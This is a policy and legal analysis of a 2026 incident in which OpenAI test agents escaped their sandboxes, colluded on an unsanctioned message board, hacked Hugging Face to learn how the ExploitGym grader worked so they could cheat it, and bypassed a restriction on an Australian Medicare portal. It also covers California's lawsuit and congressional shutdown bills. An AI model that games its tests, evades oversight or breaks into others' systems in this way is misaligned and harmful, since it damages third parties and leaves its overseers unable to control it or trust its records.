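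### The attack and the agents' motive

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. They ran on a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 and a more capable one that OpenAI hadn't released, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. Each agent was supposed to work in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet and from the other agents.

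Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI to reconstruct what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The attack lasted about two and a half days.

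OpenAI said the agents had been looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. METR's account of the motive is more specific. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat throughout ExploitGym, but they still had to get the scoring program to accept the results. They spent days trying to fool the program, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked. Storing a test's answers more securely does little to stop agents that are trying to find out how the test is graded.

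The investigators had to infer the motive from the agents' own records, and 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. OpenAI could also redact their report. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it (reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026)). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had urged companies in late July to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate or review the worst of them. OpenAI agreed to this investigation, but it could have refused.

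### Decisions that OpenAI made alone

OpenAI made at least five decisions about its tests without needing anyone's approval:

- which safeguards to switch off during a test;
- how isolated the sandboxes should be, and how to check them;
- who or what would watch the agents, and how quickly an alarm would reach a person;
- which warning signs would stop the test;
- whom to tell if something went wrong, and when.

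Switching off safeguards is the easiest of these to defend, because testing a model's full ability requires it, as the EU's Code of Practice recognises. In a letter of 4 August on behalf of several states, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) criticised OpenAI for running the agents without the classifiers that it uses on public models. Without those classifiers, the public's safety depended much more on the sandbox, and the states complained that OpenAI had failed to confirm that the sandbox was isolated.

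No American statute set a standard for isolating or monitoring a test. California's SB 53 required OpenAI to follow its own safety framework, but the law's reporting duty didn't apply because nobody had been hurt. The federal review scheme was voluntary and covered new models before release. OpenAI had signed the EU's Code, but the European Commission couldn't yet enforce the AI Act, which may not cover tests anyway.

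Bonta had one agreement with OpenAI. When he cleared its restructuring plan in 2025, the company made binding security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security (Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico). OpenAI therefore still reviewed its own models. Bonta took a similar approach that September to ChatGPT's effect on young users. "We leave it to them for the how," he told The San Francisco Standard in *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025), adding that his office was interested in the outcome.

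### The Medicare breach and what governments knew

An earlier break-in took much longer to become public. On 18 June, during an internal evaluation, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics denied it access to some information. The agent bypassed the restriction and opened non-public files. These included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor.

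OpenAI found the breach on 11 August, during a review it had begun after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox for reporting security flaws, as TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* recounts. The delay had two parts:

54 days before OpenAI noticed + 30 days before it told anyone in Canberra = 84 days

OpenAI said it had spent the 30 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. If a law had required the company to report the breach within 15 days of discovering it, the news would have come by 26 August, still 69 days after the breach. Only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI discovered the breach. Australia's own systems had also missed the intrusion, and the agency that received the email took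 five days to alert the country's cyber-intelligence service. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public about a week later. His government set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed a crime and whether the law was fit for AI agents.

American officials learned of the Hugging Face attack sooner, because OpenAI announced it on 21 July. In late September, the company disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. It eventually told Bonta's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were OpenAI's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Other developers have also disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after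 outside researchers had found them.

States reacted first. In August, a coalition of 15 demanded answers from OpenAI and wanted it to stop such tests until it had shown they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) issued a subpoena that month under the state's deceptive trade practices law. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September, served his own subpoena at the end of that month, and joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general in asking Congress to regulate large AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI safeguards and ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The most visible federal response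 was the voluntary accord of 29 September.

### California's complaint

Bonta sued OpenAI's company and foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks.

One of the two claims is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The other is for public nuisance, which means harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its value to society.

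The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges failures in most of the decisions that OpenAI had kept for itself. It says that the company deliberately removed protections from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a "flawed and exploitable" environment without proper oversight. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources. It learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and answered the subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

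Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI monitor its models and secure its test environments. He also wants it to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, return money it acquired unfairly and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If a judge counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

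Counting every misled customer separately could make the penalties far larger. But for a company of OpenAI's size, they probably matter less than an order that changes how it tests models.

According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. On 12 November, however, four non-profits sued OpenAI's rivals Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, as well as OpenAI, under the same competition law (Platkin LLP, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

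Bonta's case is still at an early stage, and no court has ruled on either claim.

### Reasonable care in a young industry

The claim that OpenAI misled the public may be the easiest to judge, because a court can compare what the company said about its tests with what it did. Deciding whether the safeguards were adequate is harder. California doesn't have to prove negligence for either of its two claims, but a judge who weighs a test's harm against its value will have to consider what a careful developer would have done. Florida filed a suit over ChatGPT in June that does plead negligence (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)).

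Courts usually begin with what others in the industry do. If every laboratory has lost control of agents, OpenAI can argue that it was no more careless than its competitors. American judges have long treated common practice as relevant but not decisive. In 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey, having missed the weather warnings because they had no working radio receivers. Radios weren't yet standard on tugs, but in 1932 a federal appeals court held the tugs' owner responsible in *The T.J. Hooper*. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt new devices.

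Hand later put the test as a formula, in a 1947 case about another barge. A precaution is due if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. Judges rarely do the sum, but it shows what the experts would argue about. Suppose that a test of Tern costs $5 million and that continuous monitoring would add 20%, roughly the computing overhead of OpenAI's new system. B is then $1 million. Suppose also that a break-in would cost its victims $30 million. The state's expert testifies that monitoring would have cut the chance of a break-in from 10% to 2%:

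0.08 × $30 million = $2.4 million

That is more than $1 million, so the developer should have paid for the monitoring. The developer's expert puts the chance without monitoring at only 4%:

0.02 × $30 million = $600,000

On that estimate, the developer acted reasonably. The result depends on a probability that nobody has measured well, as with the risk limit for a licence, though here a judge hears two competing estimates.

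California's experts would have to show that in early July 2026 a competent team would have expected the agents to try to escape, that suitable precautions were available at the time, and that those precautions would have prevented the attack or cut it short.

The evidence on the first point looks fairly strong. The state says OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The Medicare breach is weaker evidence than its date suggests. OpenAI didn't discover it until August, so the state would have to argue that the company should have noticed it sooner.

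Within weeks of the attack, OpenAI had cut risky work off from the internet and built a new monitoring system. California's evidence law doesn't let a plaintiff use such later repairs to prove negligence, since that would discourage companies from making them. Lawyers can sometimes use them for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible.

The third point will probably be the hardest to prove. An early alarm might have ended the attack within hours, but nobody can rerun July with better monitoring to check, and some of the agents' records are false. California judges must also exclude expert opinion that rests on speculation, and an estimate of what 1,200 agents would have done under different controls could easily be challenged on that ground.

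### How one case could become a rule

A trial court's judgment would bind only OpenAI. If a California appeals court upheld it, trial courts across the state would have to follow its reading of the law. Other developers would probably take notice well before an appeals court ruled. If a judge ordered OpenAI to have outsiders check its sandboxes, Tern's developer would find it hard to explain in a later lawsuit why it had never done the same.

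A settlement could have a similar effect without any finding that OpenAI broke the law. The two sides might agree on how quickly an alarm must reach a person, who inspects the test environment and when OpenAI must notify victims. Other attorneys general could then ask for the same terms. American data security standards developed partly this way. The Federal Trade Commission settled many cases against companies with poor security, and lawyers for other companies studied the settlements to learn what the agency expected. But only the state and OpenAI would negotiate the settlement, so rivals, customers and independent researchers might have no chance to object to a term before it became the norm.

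A court order would also be difficult to word. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out a Federal Trade Commission order that required a medical laboratory to run a reasonable security programme, because the order was too vague to enforce. An order to "test safely" could fail for the same reason. But if a judge requires 15-minute alerts and test machines with no network connection, the court is making an engineering decision that may be out of date within a year. As a compromise, the court could require OpenAI to propose specific controls, have an outside expert examine them and return to court to change them. Congress is considering a federal duty of care, which would leave courts with the same choice between vague and detailed standards.

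### Delay, hindsight and uneven expertise

Courts are slow compared with AI development. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the day after Bonta sued over tests of much earlier models. Santa Clara County in California sued makers of lead paint in 2000, and its public-nuisance case did not settle until 2019. A judge can order temporary measures before a trial, but the state must first show that it is likely to win or that waiting would do serious harm. The public already knows about the 80 incidents, however, because the investigation led OpenAI to disclose the number to Bonta's office.

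People who know how an event turned out tend to overrate how predictable it was, and Bonta now calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". A court can guard against this hindsight bias by relying on what OpenAI's staff wrote and saw before the attack. If an engineer reported in June that agents were reaching the internet, the danger was clear at the time. If the only sign was one odd entry among millions of log lines, the case is much weaker. Judging afterwards also has an advantage, because a court can examine how the agents got out of the sandbox, while a regulator inspecting it in June would have had to guess how they might.

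The objection about expertise is harder to answer, because a judge decides claims under the Unfair Competition Law without a jury and usually has no technical staff. Most people who have run tests on this scale work for developers, so the state may struggle to find independent witnesses. Different courts could also set different standards. Two federal courts had recently taken very different views of whether Anthropic's control over Claude was a danger to the Pentagon. But judges regularly decide technical disputes about medicine and machinery, and a California judge can appoint a neutral expert instead of choosing between the two sides' witnesses.

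A court can also compel documents and sworn testimony, which METR's investigators couldn't. But the threat of liability may make companies less open. OpenAI let METR's team in for six days, yet by the state's account it gave the Attorney General very little. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates the causes of an accident, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. No American agency has that job for AI, so California has to use the same case to find out what went wrong at OpenAI and to prove that the company was to blame.

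## Bills in Congress on who may stop a model

No American statute clearly authorizes an official to stop a developer from running a dangerous AI model. The Commerce Department stretched export-control law to shut down two models in June 2026, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on general laws about business conduct and public nuisance. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that Congress should provide that authority by statute, because a later administration can easily undo executive measures.

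Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July. Anthropic has circulated a draft of its own, and a group of senators has been negotiating another bill. The three proposals differ over who should have the power to stop a model and how strong the evidence must be:

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Senate talks |
|---|---|---|---|
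| Who sets minimum standards | A new Under Secretary of Commerce | Mostly the statute itself | Congress, through a duty of care |
| Who verifies | Private verifiers with a Commerce licence | Private evaluators on a Commerce register | Disputed |
| What justifies a halt | A present or impending catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk of similar scale | A model that officials deem unsafe |
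| Who orders it | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The government, in a form still under discussion |
| How long it lasts | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | As long as the judge orders | Unsettled |
| How a developer appeals | A hearing at Commerce, then federal court | To a higher court | To a federal court |

### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below:

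- A frontier developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later training. It must publish a report on each new model and tell Commerce about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large frontier developer has also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. It must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it did.
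- A very large frontier developer has had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion in the same period. It must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

If Tern's developer had earned $2 billion and spent $4 billion, an auditor would check whether it had kept its promises, but no verifier would judge whether the promises were adequate.

Under the state laws, a company can promise very little and still comply. The FRONTIER Act would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a promise of safeguards "appropriate to the risk" might no longer be enough. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the rules to a small company that found a cheap way to build a model as capable as Tern.

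Loss of control would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody got hurt, unlike under California's SB 53. OpenAI would have had to report the July break-in at Hugging Face within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had lost control of its agents.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

Verifiers would propose their own benchmarks and methods. The Under Secretary would license a verifier only after finding that its plan was adequate and that it was independent of the AI industry. The verifier would then judge whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

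This is quite different from a fixed risk threshold. Suppose that Tern brings people $3 billion a year in benefits and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of enabling a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The expected yearly loss is:

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

Tern passes, although its risk is ten times the limit of 1 in 10,000 that an imaginary regulator set for it earlier. If Tern brought only $900 million in benefits, it would fail with the same risk. The bill would therefore let a developer with a very useful model expose the public to more danger than a developer with a mediocre one. Economists often weigh costs and benefits this way, but here most of the benefits might go to customers while outsiders bear much of the risk. The bill doesn't define what counts as a benefit or specify how to value a life, so private verifiers would make many of those choices unless the Under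 Secretary made them by rule.

A verifier must report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften the report first. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations. It risks a penalty of up to $1 million a day if it fails to hire a verifier, withholds access or doesn't respond.

But the bill has no specific penalty for rejecting the advice. If a verifier found that Tern's risks outweighed its benefits but that no catastrophe was imminent, the developer could reply on time, decline to change anything and keep selling Tern. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might close this gap, but that clause may apply only to the verifiers.

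Developers would choose their verifiers, so a lenient one might attract more business. To discourage leniency, the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified fell short of the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Verifiers would face few other penalties, because the bill protects them from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of wilful misconduct.

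Some in the industry think such checks go too far. Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice, quoted by ArcaMax, said the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements in an earlier House proposal could put trade secrets at risk.

### Emergency orders of 45 and 90 days

A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, with or without a referral. This power covers all three tiers of developer.

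The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. Before issuing it, the Secretary would have to notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there isn't time. The order would last at most 45 days. Within ten days of receiving it, the developer could ask for a hearing, which the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chooses would conduct. Commerce would have to show the developer its evidence and decide within 30 days of the request.

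A final order requires a written finding with the facts behind it. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Before the final order, courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A model could therefore be off the market for 45 days before any judge considered whether the evidence justified the order. A developer that defied an order would risk a penalty of $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison.

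These powers are strong, but the Secretary could limit an order to certain users or uses, or have it apply only while a particular safeguard was missing. If the developer could remove the danger, the order would have to describe how.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action taken for that reason would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue.

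### Anthropic's draft

Politico revealed Anthropic's draft on 16 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 treats as catastrophic. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to stop the model, and no other federal agency or official could suspend one.

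Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, and protect whistleblowers (Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*). Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department.

The sharpest criticism comes from Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom thezvi quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Calvin said Commerce would have to prove that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would not defer to the department's view. The judge would have to consider how a halt would harm the developer, but the draft doesn't mention the harm of leaving the model running. Calvin thought the draft would leave the public less protected than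 existing law does.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and preferred some of its terms to those of the FRONTIER Act, such as giving auditors better access to information. But he thought it weaker overall because it gives the government very little power to write rules and doesn't require auditors to have a licence. Without licensing, he expects auditors to compete by offering developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

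He also gave the best argument for the draft's limits on a shutdown, which is that a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse a broad emergency power. This was a realistic concern for Anthropic, which had lost two models to one government order that year and its Pentagon business to another. Thezvi replied that a dangerous model should be taken down first and argued about afterward, since some AI accidents could be permanent. The FRONTIER Act roughly follows that sequence, with a court reviewing the shutdown later.

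Anthropic's federal affairs chief, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics on 18 October in a reply that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He defended the court's role but accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said the company would re-examine the thresholds of harm and look for ways to stop developers from seeking out lenient evaluators. He also pointed out that a judge could halt internal use of a model as well as its release.

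Anthropic also faced the opposite complaint from David Sacks, who said that a lower threshold for what counts as a frontier model could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). The June framework on which the draft is based would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains.

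### A bill written by a company it would regulate

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that the draft would regulate Anthropic, which wrote it. When Anthropic published its framework in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. In October, critics instead accused Anthropic of weakening the rules to protect its business.

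Companies often send lawmakers proposed wording. A clause isn't wrong because it suits the company that proposed it, but it does need a justification that would persuade someone else. The limit on executive power has one, because an unfair order could take a model away from any developer and its customers. It is much harder to see how the public benefits from unlicensed evaluators whom developers choose and pay. The draft became public only because someone leaked it, whereas anyone could read the FRONTIER Act once it was introduced.

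### The Senate talks and the shutdown bill

Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have led the Senate negotiations. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported in September that their bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block some models that it deemed unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

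Such a duty would bring back, at the federal level, something like what California gave up in 2025, and it could apply even to a developer that fully followed a weak framework. Its effect would depend heavily on the wording, because a developer could sincerely aim to prevent catastrophe and still run poor tests.

Stan (2026) explains in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the senators hadn't agreed on who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could enable sophisticated cyberattacks or help someone develop nuclear or biological weapons. The laboratories' nuclear work gives them expertise that private verifiers would find hard to match.

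Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House in July. It would require covered companies to keep the technical means to shut their systems down or pay up to $2 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In certain emergencies, including a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model, and a company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers.

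Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, said that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models when something goes wrong. If Congress passed both this bill and the FRONTIER Act as written, the Homeland Security secretary could order a shutdown that the FRONTIER Act reserves for the Commerce secretary.

Another bill would have created an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to a model, compared with the government's 30 days under Trump's voluntary scheme. Opponents blocked the bill in September. That month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill in which Congress itself would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public.

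### What the states would lose

Each of the three main proposals would override some state laws. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers regarding outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure of catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 is already in force, so the state could argue that the law's obligations aren't new. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, along with the New York and Illinois laws, among the statutes the clause is meant to cover.

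The preemption clause has no delayed start, but developers would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks. California might therefore have to stop enforcing its own law, SB 53, months before the federal duty took its place.

States would lose the power to write their own rules on these subjects, but their attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers under a stronger federal law. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, as under SB 53, but it would apply again for each day the violation continued, so a developer that went 100 days without a required framework could owe $100 million. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could probably continue, because the bill preserves general laws that don't single out AI developers.

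Anthropic's draft would restrict the states more. According to Calvin, it appears designed to stop them from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model to prevent an imminent catastrophe. In June, Anthropic had said that Congress shouldn't override state law without passing a federal law "at least as strong" as the company's own framework (The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, questioned whether the draft met that standard. Cimino promised to rewrite the clause so that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating developers' ability to shut models down.

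The usual argument for preemption is that companies shouldn't have to follow different rules in every state. This argument supports having one form for reporting incidents more strongly than it supports stopping a state court from acting in an emergency when federal officials won't. Even supporters of a federal law can object to broad preemption. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called an earlier proposal, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework yet but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

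### The June jailbreak under the two texts

The Fable 5 jailbreak that Amazon's researchers reported in June shows how the two texts would work in practice. According to Anthropic's tests, the jailbreak exposed only flaws that rival models could also find, and the government disclosed no specific threat. Hoefer (2026) warned at the time, in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, that nearly all the public evidence was second-hand and that much of it came from people with a stake in the dispute.

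**Under the FRONTIER Act**, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could probably have issued a provisional order based on Amazon's report. The catastrophic risks in the bill include helping someone develop a cyber weapon with "assistance that is not publicly available". Anthropic would have answered that rival models made the same assistance public. Lutnick could have replied that a separate clause on publicly accessible information doesn't let a developer cite another AI model as the public source. The bill also defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, the risk has to exist now even if the catastrophe isn't near, so an official could argue that the risk was present as soon as the jailbreak worked.

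Lutnick would have had to either give Anthropic a chance to fix the fault or explain in writing why he couldn't wait. An order served on 12 June could have lasted until 27 July. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing that evening, Commerce would have had until 12 July to decide. The real controls ended on 30 June, so the episode could have passed without a hearing or a ruling on the evidence.

A final order would have been much harder to defend. Lutnick would have needed a written finding of a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage. A court would probably have asked why models that could find the same flaws stayed on sale, and there is no good answer in the public evidence. Officials told Fox Business that the technique unlocked the model's full hacking ability, and proof of that could have changed the result.

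**Under Anthropic's draft**, the public evidence would almost certainly not have been enough to stop the model. Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that a cyberattack on that scale was foreseeable and imminent. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* describes the finding as a potentially narrow jailbreak, and Katie Moussouris thought the information it produced was far more useful to defenders than to attackers. If Calvin's reading is right, Commerce would also have had to show that nothing short of a halt would work, but Anthropic soon trained a classifier that blocked the technique. A judge might have ordered a short suspension while Anthropic trained the classifier, but only with evidence that someone was likely to use the jailbreak for a very large attack.

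The shutdown bill probably wouldn't have applied to Fable either. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the bill's orders as a response to AI systems that cause certain catastrophic incidents, and Fable hadn't caused one.

Neither main text would clearly have stopped Lutnick from sending his letter. Mayer Brown identifies the letter's grounds as the control of emerging technology and the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models. The FRONTIER Act makes emergency orders exclusive only for actions based substantially on imminent catastrophic risk, so Commerce could claim it had acted for another reason, and a court would have to decide whether to believe it. Cimino has said that Anthropic's draft wouldn't replace export controls. To prevent a repeat of June, Congress would have to limit the use of export controls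 against AI models as well as create a new power.

### Where the proposals stand after the elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

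The FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring, but neither chamber has passed it. In January, Trahan will be in the majority and Obernolte in the minority. Frank Pallone, a Democrat, is in line to chair the House Energy and Commerce Committee (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). Lieu plans to keep pushing the shutdown bill, and supporters of the AI Safety Board would have to start again.

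Anthropic's draft was still preliminary and private when Baker Botts described it in early November. No member of Congress is known to have introduced it, and the company has promised a revision.

The Senate negotiators had published no text by mid-September. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources that month who said the negotiators' bill was the only viable one before 2027. Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's agenda in January, which should strengthen Cantwell's case for government testing.

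The new majority hasn't settled on a bill of its own. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that there was no consensus on the core ideas or on whether to override state laws. Wiener has won a seat in the House and will be able to vote on the question.

President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the AI industry. If he vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. On the present count, at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join every Democrat.
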